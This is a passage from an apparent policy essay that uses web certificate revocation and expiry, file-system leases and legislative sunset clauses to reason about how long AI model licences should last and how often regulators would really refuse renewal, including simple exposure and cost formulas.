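*Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traced the persistent problems at Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, back to 2020. On 27 June 2024, a month before DigiCert's report, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust's new certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Many of those failures were late revocations, according to the blog post on the Alegeus filing. An authority that browsers reject has very little left to sell, so the threat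 of removal makes it weigh its customers' complaints against an immediate loss of its own. DigiCert never said that Google's decision had influenced it, but it almost certainly knew about the decision.

Google also took care to limit visible harm. Chrome blocked only certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024, more than four months after the announcement. Older certificates worked until they expired, and Google noted that a website could put off the problem by getting a new Entrust certificate before the cutoff. Google chose to let existing permissions run out even though it controlled both the rule and the browser that enforced it.

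DigiCert's customers also had less to lose than the holder of an AI licence would. They could get a new certificate for the same website, often within hours, and those who resisted wanted only a few more days. A developer whose model loses its licence has no replacement to install, so it has reason to resist for as long as it can. Governments can act quickly against a large developer, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but when a regulator is slow, there is seldom anyone above it who can remove it as Google could remove DigiCert.

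### What the industry changed

*Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation* (Wilson, September 2024) suggested on Mozilla's behalf that certificate authorities should revoke by default, and delay only if a customer explicitly asked and supplied the necessary information. That would have ruled out a blanket delay like DigiCert's. Mozilla adopted a simpler policy in March 2025. Its *Enhancing CA Practices* restated that Mozilla grants no exceptions to revocation deadlines, and required authorities to write contracts that oblige customers to cooperate with those deadlines. It also required them to have a tested plan for mass revocation and to get an outside assessment of it.

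Mozilla considered requiring certificate authorities to revoke a sample of 30 live certificates as a test. In the discussion of *MRSP 3.0*, one authority objected that its contracts did not allow it to cut off paying customers for practice, and Chrome's staff also opposed such "fire drills". The final policy requires only that authorities show their revocation plans are feasible through regular testing. In July 2025 the wider industry adopted a similar rule, with annual tests, in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025). Certificate authorities voted 29 to 0 in favour, and Entrust abstained.

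These plans have to cover how the authority will contact customers and who decides what, both of which went badly at DigiCert. But DigiCert could already revoke everything in 90 minutes. It lacked customers who could cope with a revocation that fast and managers willing to go ahead when some customers couldn't. An exercise in which nobody loses a working certificate doesn't test either very well. Automatic replacement probably helps more. Let's Encrypt kept its promise by developing a protocol that lets an authority tell a customer's software to fetch a new certificate early, and DigiCert has since adopted it.

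The industry has made less progress on court orders. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 64 Meeting in Tokyo, Japan* (2025) record that members discussed requiring certificate authorities to challenge any order that blocks a revocation. The speaker conceded that this would not have helped DigiCert, because getting an order dissolved takes at least two days under US federal rules. He still thought it worthwhile, because a judge who had heard the other side might publish an opinion that later judges could find. Until an order is dissolved, the authority must obey it, even if the court was wrong to grant it. Others had wanted contracts to treat suing to block a revocation as a breach, but DigiCert's lawyers advised that courts would not enforce a ban on going to court and that the clause could endanger the whole contract.

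Strict deadlines also affect how authorities write their own rules. An authority may have to revoke certificates that depart from its published practices, and in March 2026 members of the CA/Browser Forum (2026) noted that the more explicit these documents are, the more ways an authority can break them and have to revoke. This gives authorities a reason to write vaguely. An AI developer negotiating its licence conditions would have the same reason to prefer "appropriate testing" to a list of named tests with pass marks, and so would a regulator that dreaded having to act on a failure.

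## Choosing how long a permission lasts

An issuer that uses default expiry has to choose a term. A short term limits how long a dangerous holder can carry on, but it makes every holder renew more often, and each renewal costs money and can go wrong. Computer scientists faced the same trade-off when they designed shared file systems in the 1980s, and found that a term of about ten seconds worked well.

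### Leases

Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989) is about stopping computers from using out-of-date copies of files. In the system they studied, workstations shared a central server and kept copies of the files they used often, to avoid fetching them again. When somebody changed the original, the copies became out of date. The server could warn every workstation before a change, but if a workstation had crashed or lost its connection, the server would have to wait for it indefinitely, or make the change and risk the workstation using the old version.

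A lease avoids both by giving the workstation "specified rights over property for a limited period", in this case the right to use its copy without checking with the server. Before changing a file, the server asks each leaseholder to agree. If one doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease runs out and then makes the change, which is safe because the workstation must stop using its copy when the lease ends. The server can therefore end a permission held by a machine it can't reach, which certificate authorities struggled to do by revocation.

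A workstation whose lease has a term of zero has to ask the server every time it opens a file. An unlimited term removes the need to ask, but a crashed workstation can then block a change forever. Gray and Cheriton recorded a workstation that read files about 0.86 times a second. With a ten-second lease, it would make one request and then read files eight or nine more times without asking, cutting requests to about a tenth. The server's total traffic would be 27% lower than with no leases and only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended. Terms much longer than ten seconds would reduce traffic by almost nothing more and would make everyone wait longer after a crash.

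A very short lease can be worse than none. Part of the term passes while the server's message is in transit, so the lease may be over when it arrives, yet the server still has to honour it for the full term. An AI licence with a three-month term would have a similar problem if the safety tests for each renewal took three months. Leases also depend on accurate clocks. A workstation with a slow clock will go on using a file after the lease has ended by the server's clock, and a company that checks its own licence on its own machines could set the clock back deliberately.

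Some files, such as common programs, are on every workstation and rarely change. For these, Gray and Cheriton suggested that the server regularly broadcast one message extending everybody's leases on them, leaving out any file about to change. The server then needs no list of leaseholders and never contacts them individually. Naor and Nissim designed something similar for certificates in *Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update* (1998), with a single message that updates all of them.

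### Who should choose the term

In 1998, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* that the party relying on a certificate should decide how recent it must be, because that party suffers if the certificate is wrong. For example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room might require proof of employment no more than a day old, which a revocation list published weekly can't provide. Rivest proposed that the employee supply the proof, and thought the simplest kind was a newly issued certificate, which someone who had just been fired could not get.

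Rivest also proposed giving each certificate two end dates. The issuer would guarantee it until the earlier date and only expect it to remain good until the later one, so a relying party with little at stake could accept it for longer. For stolen keys, he proposed a separate agency that would collect reports of theft and give each holder a dated statement that it had received none about that holder's key. The holder would need a fresh statement whenever a relying party asked for one, a requirement much like the later Must-Staple.

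McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, examined three settings and concluded that revocation lists are sometimes the most efficient method. Li and Feigenbaum give a good example in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*. A company web server that checks thousands of employees' certificates can download one list, which is more efficient than making every employee obtain a proof.

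McDaniel and Rubin also doubted that the relying party runs the greatest risk. They argued that a shopper who sends a credit card number to a fake shop has limited liability, while the real shop loses its reputation. Li and Feigenbaum replied that the shopper or the shopper's insurer still loses the most in any single fraud. They added that only the relying party can enforce a limit when it makes the decision, whatever others recommend.

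McDaniel and Rubin's position is the stronger one for AI permissions, though for a different reason from theirs. A cloud provider earns fees from running a dangerous model, so it would choose a long term. The people whose water supply could fail because of the model bear the risk, and they may never have heard of the provider or the model's developer. Rivest's principle that whoever bears the risk should decide therefore favours a maximum term set by an issuer acting for the public. Cautious relying parties could still require more recent assessments. A hospital, for example, might refuse to use any model that had not been assessed in the past month, even if the model's licence lasted six months.

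### From 39 months to 47 days

Certificate terms began to fall quickly after the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the maximum for ordinary certificates from 39 months to 825 days. In 2019 Forum members considered a proposal for roughly yearly renewal. It described certificate lifetimes as the greatest protection users had at the time. It also noted that some authorities had backdated certificates to escape rules that applied from a certain date, a trick that works less well when old certificates soon expire. Browsers began enforcing a limit of 398 days in September 2020, which allowed for a leap year, a month to renew, and one extra day.

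The present schedule comes from the CA/Browser Forum's *SC-081v3* (2025). The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). Certificate authorities had reason to dislike the change, since all their customers would have to renew more often, but 25 of the 30 that voted were in favour, according to Zacharopoulos's *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (2025). In July 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) aligned the rules for extended-validation certificates, a more expensive kind, with no votes against.

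The 2025 ballot also shortened a less visible period, the time for which an authority can reuse a check that the applicant controls the domain when it issues a new certificate. The maximum age of that check will fall from 398 days to 10 (Clint Wilson, *Voting Period Begins*, 2025). When certificates could also last 398 days, an authority could issue one on the last day that the check was usable, and the check would be 796 days old by the time the certificate expired. From 2029 the maximum will be 57 days. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by renewing a licence every month on the basis of last year's safety tests, which would make the licence look short-lived even though nobody had examined the model for a year.

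These terms would be unworkable if people had to renew certificates by hand. Software on the web server can do it automatically by requesting a new certificate, publishing the random string that proves control of the domain, and installing the certificate. Few websites had such software when Let's Encrypt started in 2015. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day term to push owners towards automation while leaving manual renewal possible. Automation is now common enough that Let's Encrypt plans to reduce the maximum term to 45 days by February 2028.

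Even automatic systems needed changes, because some renewal programs wait 60 days, which is fine for a 90-day certificate but lets a 45-day one expire. Let's Encrypt will therefore go to 64 days first, in February 2027, as a user explained in the forum thread *Why the intermediate jump to 64 day certs*. Owners have been able to try 45-day certificates early since 13 May 2026, according to heise's *Web PKI*. Let's Encrypt would prefer the renewal software to ask the authority when to renew. If the software can't do that, it should renew about two-thirds of the way through the certificate's term, according to Linuxiac's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days by 2028*. For a 45-day certificate, that leaves 15 days to fix a failed renewal before the website goes down, compared with 30 days for a 90-day one.

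Much shorter terms are already available. Let's Encrypt issued its first six-day certificate, to itself, in early 2025, according to *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, published by its parent organisation, ISRG. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) opened them to all its users in January 2026. They last 160 hours, or about six and two-thirds days. Helme (2026) promptly published instructions for getting one. Huston wrote for APNIC that April that, to his knowledge, nobody had taken up Langley's idea of certificates that last only a few days, but Let's Encrypt already had. Its six-day certificates are optional, and it has no plan to make them the default. The vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days, so there is little experience of running a large part of the web on six-day certificates.

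### What shorter certificates would prevent

In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) estimated how much it would help to shorten certificates' terms. They searched 5 billion certificates from public logs for "stale" ones, which were still valid although an outsider had the key. They identified stolen keys from revocation lists that gave theft as the reason. To find domains whose previous owner still had a working certificate, they compared certificates with registration records for .com and .net domains. They also used daily scans to find websites that had left Cloudflare, which had managed their certificates and so still had the keys.

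Stolen keys made 286,000 certificates stale over about 19 months. Changes of domain ownership made 7.7 million stale over about eight years, and customers leaving Cloudflare made 854,000 stale in three months. Most of these cases involved no crime or mistake. A business had sold a domain or changed supplier, and the certificate still contained details that had been true when the authority issued it but no longer were.

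The researchers then simulated a 90-day limit. They shortened every longer certificate to 90 days and counted how many days the certificates would have been stale. The total fell by 87% for domains that changed hands, and by 75% for both stolen keys and departures from Cloudflare. The 75% reduction in the paper's abstract is therefore a reduction in stale days.

The number of certificates that ever became stale would have fallen much less. The limit would have prevented up to 56% of stale certificates where a domain changed hands, up to 50% in the Cloudflare cases, and only about 1% where a key was stolen. Nearly all the recorded thefts happened within 90 days of issue, so a 90-day certificate would still have been valid when the thief got the key, but it would have expired much sooner. For the same limit, the paper's introduction reports 42–70% fewer stale certificates and 29–67% fewer stale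 days, which doesn't match the results later in the paper. The later figures are safer to use because the paper explains how it calculated them.

The estimates of prevented cases are upper limits, because they assume that nobody would have renewed a certificate that was about to become stale. Automatic renewal makes this assumption less likely to hold, since software will renew a certificate even when the owner is about to sell the domain and would probably not bother to renew it by hand. Ma and colleagues also had no data on whether outsiders misused the keys. They checked 100,000 of the domains that had changed hands and found that about 1% showed signs of malicious activity while the suspect owner held a certificate that later became stale.

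Cutting a certificate's term from 90 to 45 days helps a lot against a former owner or hosting company, which can misuse a key on any day that it works. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, a 90-day limit left between 13% and 25% of the original stale days, depending on the type of event, while a 45-day limit left between 2% and 10%. The cut helps little against an attacker who steals a key and uses it at once. Huston doubts that shorter terms make the web much safer because, he argues, attackers now do their damage in minutes, so a 45-day certificate is hardly better than a 90-day one, and even seven days may be no better than 45.

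AI systems can do harm suddenly or gradually. If somebody copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in one afternoon, or a model causes a disaster in a single incident, no practical term would end the permission in time. But a model that helps novices attack water systems becomes more dangerous the longer it remains available, as more people discover what it can do. Ending its licence in June is worse than ending it in March, but much better than ending it the following year.

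### Average exposure

How much expiry helps also depends on how well revocation works. Suppose the event that should end a permission, such as the discovery of a dangerous fault, is equally likely to happen on any day of a term of T days. If the issuer never revokes the permission but refuses to renew it, the average exposure, meaning the time the permission stays in force after the event, is T/2 days, or 23.5 days for a 47-day certificate.

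Now suppose the issuer does revoke, and the revocation takes d days to reach a relying party. If more than d days of the term remain, the exposure is d. If less time remains, the permission expires before the revocation arrives. The chance of that is d/T, and the exposure is then d/2 on average instead of d. The average is therefore d − d²/2T, as long as d is no longer than the term. If the revocation reaches only a share r of relying parties, the others have to wait for expiry, and the average over all of them is:

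**average exposure = (1 − r) × T/2 + r × (d − d²/2T)**

With a 398-day term and a revocation that reaches 90% of relying parties after a day, the average exposure is 20.8 days. The table compares this with the average exposure, in days, for other terms.

| Term | No revocation | Revocation reaches 90% after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 199 | 20.8 |
| 200 days | 100 | 10.9 |
| 100 days | 50 | 5.9 |
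| 47 days | 23.5 | 3.2 |
| 160 hours | 3.3 | 1.2 |

With fairly good revocation, a 398-day permission has about the same average exposure as a 47-day permission without revocation, and a 47-day permission has about the same average exposure as a six-day one without it.

When the term is long, the number of relying parties a revocation reaches matters much more than how fast it reaches them. In the first row, 19.9 of the 20.8 days come from the tenth of relying parties that never receive the revocation. Cutting the delay from a day to an hour would reduce the average by less than a day, while reaching half of that tenth would reduce it by nearly ten days. A regulator with a small budget should therefore complete its list of cloud providers before it buys a faster messaging system.

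Exposure also varies widely around the average. With a 398-day term, nine in ten relying parties stop within about a day, and the rest continue for 199 days on average and for as long as 398. If a single cloud provider runs the model, r is better read as the probability that the revocation works at all, including the chance that the issuer is willing to order it. The most likely exposure is then one day, with a one-in-ten chance of several months. An issuer that worries mainly about the worst case should look at T, because only the term sets an upper limit.

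The assumption that events are evenly spread is often wrong. In the data from Ma and colleagues, half of the certificates with stolen keys had about 398 days left when the theft was discovered, so their exposure without revocation was close to T, about twice the formula's T/2. A single breach at the hosting company GoDaddy caused about 65% of these cases, so the pattern may not be typical of key theft. Faults in AI models probably are found early, though, because a release suddenly lets thousands of outsiders test the model. This is a reason to make the first term of a licence shorter than later ones.

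### The cheapest term

The exposure formula always favours a shorter term, because it leaves out the cost of renewing. To include it, let K be the cost of one renewal, λ the number of events a year that should end the permission, and H the harm caused by a year of exposure. If T is now in years, the holder renews 1/T times a year, at a yearly cost of K/T. Without revocation each bad event leads to T/2 years of exposure on average, so the expected harm is λHT/2 a year. The total is:

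**yearly cost = K/T + λHT/2**

As the term gets longer, the cost of renewal falls and the expected harm rises. The total is lowest where a slightly longer term would save exactly as much on renewals as it added in harm, which gives:

**cheapest term = √(2K / λH)**

Suppose a renewal costs $50,000, a bad event happens once every five years on average (λ = 0.2), and a year of exposure does $50 million of harm. The cheapest term is 0.1 year, or about five weeks, with renewals costing $500,000 a year and expected harm of another $500,000. A one-year term would save the holder $450,000 a year on renewals but raise the expected harm to $5 million a year.

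K has to include the cost of shutting down good systems by mistake. The $50,000 might consist of $20,000 for tests and paperwork plus a 1% chance that a late decision takes a good system off the market at a cost of $3 million. If the issuer is badly run and the chance is 10%, K rises to $320,000 and the cheapest term increases to about three months. A slow issuer should therefore use longer terms, even though its slowness would also make it bad at revocation.

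Nobody knows λ or H accurately for an AI model, but the square root reduces the effect of errors. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the cheapest term is half as long, and an issuer using the original estimate would pay 25% more in total than necessary. But estimates of catastrophic risk often differ by much more than a factor of four. If a year of exposure would do $5 billion of harm, the cheapest term in the example falls to under four days, and no serious safety review could be repeated that often. The sensible response would be to stop the model until the danger was fixed, or to find a cheaper check to run between full reviews.

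The formula also explains why certificate terms could fall so far once software handled the renewals. The best term varies with the square root of the renewal cost, so if everything else stays the same, cutting the term from 398 days to 47 makes sense when renewals become about 72 times cheaper. The cost probably fell by at least that much for owners who had been renewing by hand. An AI agent's access token also costs almost nothing to renew, so its term can be minutes or hours. A model licence costs more to renew, because doing it properly means testing the model again. In the invented case, with the same risk and harm, the six-month term would be cheapest if a renewal cost $1.25 million, which is believable if that pays for several weeks of expert work.

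Effective revocation allows longer terms. If revocations reach a share r of relying parties quickly, only the rest remain exposed until expiry, and the optimal term becomes roughly √(2K / ((1 − r)λH)). With r at 90%, the five weeks in the example become nearly four months. An issuer should be careful about lengthening terms on this basis, because the revocation system may never have faced a holder determined to resist.

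These formulas assume that harm grows steadily with time, so they don't help choose a term for a model that might do all its damage in an hour. They also assume that each renewal takes the same work however often it happens, but reviewers who see the same model every five weeks might work faster, or they might stop reading carefully.

But the most important assumption is that the issuer will notice a bad holder at the next renewal and refuse to renew. If it catches a bad holder only half the time, the permission lasts one extra term on average, which triples the average exposure. If it renews every permission automatically, the exposure has no limit, no matter how short the term is.

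## Making refusal to renew a real possibility

An end date stops a dangerous holder only if the issuer is sometimes willing to refuse a renewal. Legislatures have been deciding whether to renew laws for centuries, because many laws have sunset clauses. In theory, such laws should be easy to end. Repealing an ordinary US law takes a new law, which the president or either chamber of Congress can usually block. If the law has a sunset clause, blocking the renewal is enough. Elbridge Gerry made this argument in the First Congress when it debated an end date for a law on import duties, as Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007).

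### How often laws with end dates end

Gersen reviewed American examples from colonial times onwards and concluded that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination was the norm. Congress extended a tax credit meant to encourage hiring, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. It renewed some environmental laws with extensive amendments and others by changing only the end date. Gersen gave examples but didn't count how many laws were renewed, so his article establishes that Congress sometimes refuses to renew but not how often.

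The nearest thing to a count comes from Israel. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reported that most of the temporary laws he studied had expired, contrary to the common belief that such laws rarely do. He also found that temporary laws had grown from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, to 15.41% in the nineteenth.

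This is encouraging, but many temporary laws deal with temporary needs. Israel's first temporary law, in 1949, let the Speaker of the Knesset take over the president's powers while the president was abroad, according to *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020). That law could end without anyone refusing to renew it. An AI regulator needs to know how often a legislature refuses a renewal that somebody badly wants, which can't be worked out from the share of all temporary laws that expire.

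Kotler Hadari found that laws kept being extended when somebody wanted them renewed. Successive extensions, at a minister's sole discretion, had kept a law letting security guards take their work guns home in force for five years, and campaigners complained that nobody had collected data on its effects. The government declared a state of emergency in 1948, and the Knesset had extended it every year since. Israel's security may have justified many of those extensions, but after about seventy in a row, few people can have expected the Knesset to refuse the next one. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that members find an extension easy to approve because the Knesset has already approved the law once.

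End dates also affect the original decision. Bar-Siman-Tov and his colleagues found members of the Knesset who said they would oppose a law if it were permanent but support it if it were temporary. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, estimated how much a sunset clause improves a bill's chance of passing the US Congress. Simply comparing bills with and without the clause would mislead, because sponsors may add one when a bill is already in trouble. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children the legislator had, assuming that it influences the choice of a sunset clause but has no other effect on the bill's chances. They estimated the average effect of a clause at 60%, and at about 20% for the bills that actually had one. The assumption is rather odd, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

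If end dates make approval easier, they can do harm when renewal is a formality. A regulator with doubts about a model might refuse a permanent licence but grant one for six months, expecting to review the decision when the licence expires. If it then keeps renewing the licence out of habit, the model in effect has the permanent licence that the regulator would have refused. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, argue against using temporary laws merely to overcome opposition.

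### State sunset reviews

Colorado passed a law in 1976 that put end dates on state agencies, and about half the US states eventually adopted similar laws. Because these laws require regular reviews, they resemble a licensing scheme more than a single sunset clause does. West Virginia University's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the process in Texas. The agency first evaluates itself. The staff of a sunset commission then do their own analysis of its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. According to the Mercatus Center, reviewers in such systems can recommend ending the agency, continuing it with changes or leaving it as it is.

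Enthusiasm faded quickly. Gersen notes that the reviews were expensive for agencies and legislators, who saw few clear benefits. He quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that the states had abolished "only trivial regulations", which they would probably have repealed anyway.

Jones and Quandt were more positive in *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), which covers the states from 1963 to 2022. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, they separated sunset laws for agencies from those for individual rules and those led by the executive. They then compared changes in states that adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't, and also compared each adopting state with a blend of other states. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which favours sunset laws.

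In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adopting a sunset law was associated with a 27% rise in real GDP per person within ten years, or roughly $9,000. That is a large effect to attribute to a review procedure. Quandt acknowledges that the estimate shrinks meaningfully when hard-to-match states are excluded, and that some groups of states had negative results. GDP also doesn't show whether any agency closed.

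The more useful finding is that the gains tapered off about five years after adoption. Quandt thinks early reviews cleared out a backlog of low-value agencies, and the remaining agencies then learned how to survive. He infers this from income figures and did not observe the reviews, but it is plausible. AI licensing could go the same way, with developers soon learning what reviewers look for and reviewers getting used to approving renewals.

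### Who wanted the renewal

The 1994 federal ban on certain assault weapons had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. Renewal would have benefited people who might otherwise be shot, but they had no way of knowing who they were. The National Rifle Association represented the many gun owners who wanted the ban to end, and Gersen cites reporting that its lobbying, together with election-year politics, defeated the renewal. Because the restriction would expire by default, its organised opponents only had to prevent a vote. AI developers would be in the same position when the testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill came up for renewal.

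When a power or a benefit has an end date, the organised side usually wants renewal. Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, and about half the new investigative powers it gave agencies were due to end in 2005. After an intense debate and a three-month extension, Congress renewed most of those powers in March 2006.

But organised beneficiaries don't always get their way. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share data about cyberattacks with the federal government. In *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (2026), DiMolfetta counted 35 industry groups lobbying to renew it. The groups, which include banks and utilities, want it extended to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). *Congress Has Let the Government's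 Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the law has nevertheless lapsed twice, and that experts consulted by the government's auditors want it renewed for the long term. A stopgap funding bill keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. Hardly anyone in the dispute seems to think that companies should stop sharing the data, so the lapses don't reflect a judgment that the law should end.

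The most important recent case is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an end date and kept renewing it. The agencies depend on it heavily, and the government says it contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefings. It lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026, after a House vote on renewal failed (DiMolfetta, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, 2026). Members of both parties had helped to defeat a short extension (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026).

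Privacy campaigners had for years wanted Section 702 to lapse, and McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, celebrated for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Congress let it lapse partly through deadlock and partly because of who would control the surveillance, not simply because it had come to agree with the campaigners. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that he couldn't pass and that had nothing to do with surveillance. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist from a mortgage agency, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The objection to Pulte was relevant to surveillance because whether an agency should have a dangerous power depends partly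 on who runs it.

The lapse also didn't stop the surveillance. Under transition rules, court orders already issued under Section 702 remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended, and companies must still cooperate. In 2008 the same court held that it could enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

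These rules gave the agencies time to adjust, but also took the urgency out of the dispute. A month after the lapse, members of Congress seemed in no hurry to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). By November, the heads of the intelligence agencies were asking Congress to restore Section 702, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress may well do so before any collection has had to stop. An AI permit could also expire without immediate effect if, for example, a developer's licence ended but its contracts let customers keep using the model for another year.

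None of these cases clearly shows a legislature reviewing a permission, finding it no longer justified, and refusing to renew it against the wishes of an organised holder. The law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, comes closer. Congress renewed it several times before letting it end. However, the people who could have been investigated were politicians, so members of Congress gave up little by refusing to renew it.

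### Favours in return for renewal

Every renewal gives somebody a chance to demand something in return. Gersen describes the economics. Suppose a permission is worth $10 million a year to a company, which values each year's profit at 95% of the previous year's. A permanent permission is then worth $200 million to the company, and a five-year one about $45 million. The company will spend less on lobbying for the five-year permission, but it will have to lobby again at each renewal, and legislators may collect more in total than they would from a permanent one. By the first renewal the company may also have built a business around the permission, so it has more to lose than when it first applied.

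Legislators often want policy rather than money. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the cyber law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Trump's voting bill was a bigger demand of the same kind. An official who decides on AI licences could ask a developer for something unrelated to safety, such as a change in how its model answers political questions. The demand would be hard to prove, because a developer that wants its licence renewed has good reason not to report it. A closed list of grounds for refusal would limit the official's bargaining power, but not by much if the grounds were vague.

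Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* criticises sunset clauses mainly for their effect on tax law. Budget rules make a temporary tax cut look cheap because the official cost covers only the years before the cut expires, even if everyone expects Congress to renew it. At the end of 2010, Congress renewed several large temporary cuts, including reduced rates on dividends and capital gains. Kysar concludes that permanent laws better promote prudent lawmaking. A regulator could make the same mistake by counting only the risk a model poses during a six-month licence when the developer will probably keep the licence for years.

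Defenders of end dates reply that the review is useful even if nothing lapses. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would oblige Congress "to deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot". He thought a regular debate would alert the public if the government was going too far, though he did not expect Congress to disband the army every two years. Adler and Walker (2023) make a modern version of the argument. They want Congress to reauthorise regulatory laws more regularly, with sunset clauses where needed, because agencies otherwise operate for decades on old instructions.

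Section 702 offers some support for this. Himes, who supports the programme, says in *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* that Congress made more than fifty reforms when it renewed Section 702 in 2024. One reform wrote into law the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' messages. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI had adopted the procedures before Congress acted, so the 2024 law doesn't explain the whole drop. But the approaching end date may have encouraged the FBI to behave better, which is how the defenders think a deadline should work.

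Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. She also pointed out that the 2024 law greatly expanded the range of companies the government could compel to help. The renewal therefore widened the surveillance power while tightening the rules for the FBI. A deadline forces people to negotiate, but the holder of the permission takes part in the negotiation and can gain a broader permission than before.

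On balance, the defence is right that renewals can improve a permission without ending it. An AI developer that fears losing its licence may fix a fault before the review. But this works only if the developer believes the regulator might refuse, and each routine renewal makes that harder to believe. Quandt's recommendations for states follow from this: require a positive vote to continue, avoid automatic extensions, and make renewal an active choice.

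### The cost of routine renewal

The cost of reluctance can be worked out roughly. Suppose something happens during a term of length T that ought to end the permission, and the issuer refuses at each renewal with probability q. As in the earlier exposure formula, half a term passes on average before the first renewal. The issuer then needs 1/q decisions on average to reach a refusal. Each decision before that one adds a full term, so there are 1/q − 1 extra terms on average:

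**average exposure = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)**

With a one-year term and a one-in-ten chance of refusal, the average exposure is 9.5 years. The table gives the average exposure in years for other values.

| Chance of refusal at each renewal | One-year term | Six-month term |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| 5% | 19.5 | 9.75 |
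| 2% | 49.5 | 24.75 |

Halving the term halves the exposure only if the reviews stay equally good. If the same staff have to do twice as many reviews and become half as likely to refuse a bad holder, a one-year term with a 10% chance of refusal becomes a six-month term with a 5% chance. The average exposure then rises slightly, from 9.5 years to 9.75, despite twice as many renewals. An issuer that seldom refuses should therefore improve its reviews before it shortens its terms.

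Nobody has measured q for legislatures, which is the chance that they refuse to renew a permission when it ought to end. Bar-Siman-Tov found that most temporary laws expired, but that finding covers a different group, including laws that nobody wanted any longer. To estimate q, a researcher would need a list of laws that should have ended, and people would disagree about what belonged on it. Deadlock makes q even harder to estimate. It raises q because it sometimes ends bad laws, but it can end good ones just as easily.

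The formula also assumes that each renewal decision is independent of the others. In practice, the reasons for one decision tend to apply to the next, since the holder has the same lobbyists and the reviewers may run the same tests and miss the same fault. Suppose half of the bad holders face an 18% chance of refusal at each yearly renewal, and the other half, with better lawyers, face only 2%. The average chance of refusal at the first renewal is still 10%, but the average exposure is now about 27 years instead of 9.5. Nearly all of that exposure comes from the holders with better lawyers, who average 49.5 years each.

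The chance of refusal can also change over time. It falls if reviewers treat an earlier approval as a reason to approve again, as Bar-Siman-Tov says members of the Knesset do. It rises if evidence against the holder accumulates, or if an early decision was a mistake made in a panic. Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially useful after a shock such as a terrorist attack, because legislators will reconsider them when they are calmer. Both could happen with a new AI model, since each year of use would reveal more about its faults but also give it more customers who wanted to keep it.

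### Checking a fact and making a judgement

When a web certificate comes up for renewal, software can check whether the applicant still controls the domain. Because this is a question of fact, no official has to defend a refusal, and lobbying can't change the result. An applicant who has sold the domain will almost certainly be refused.

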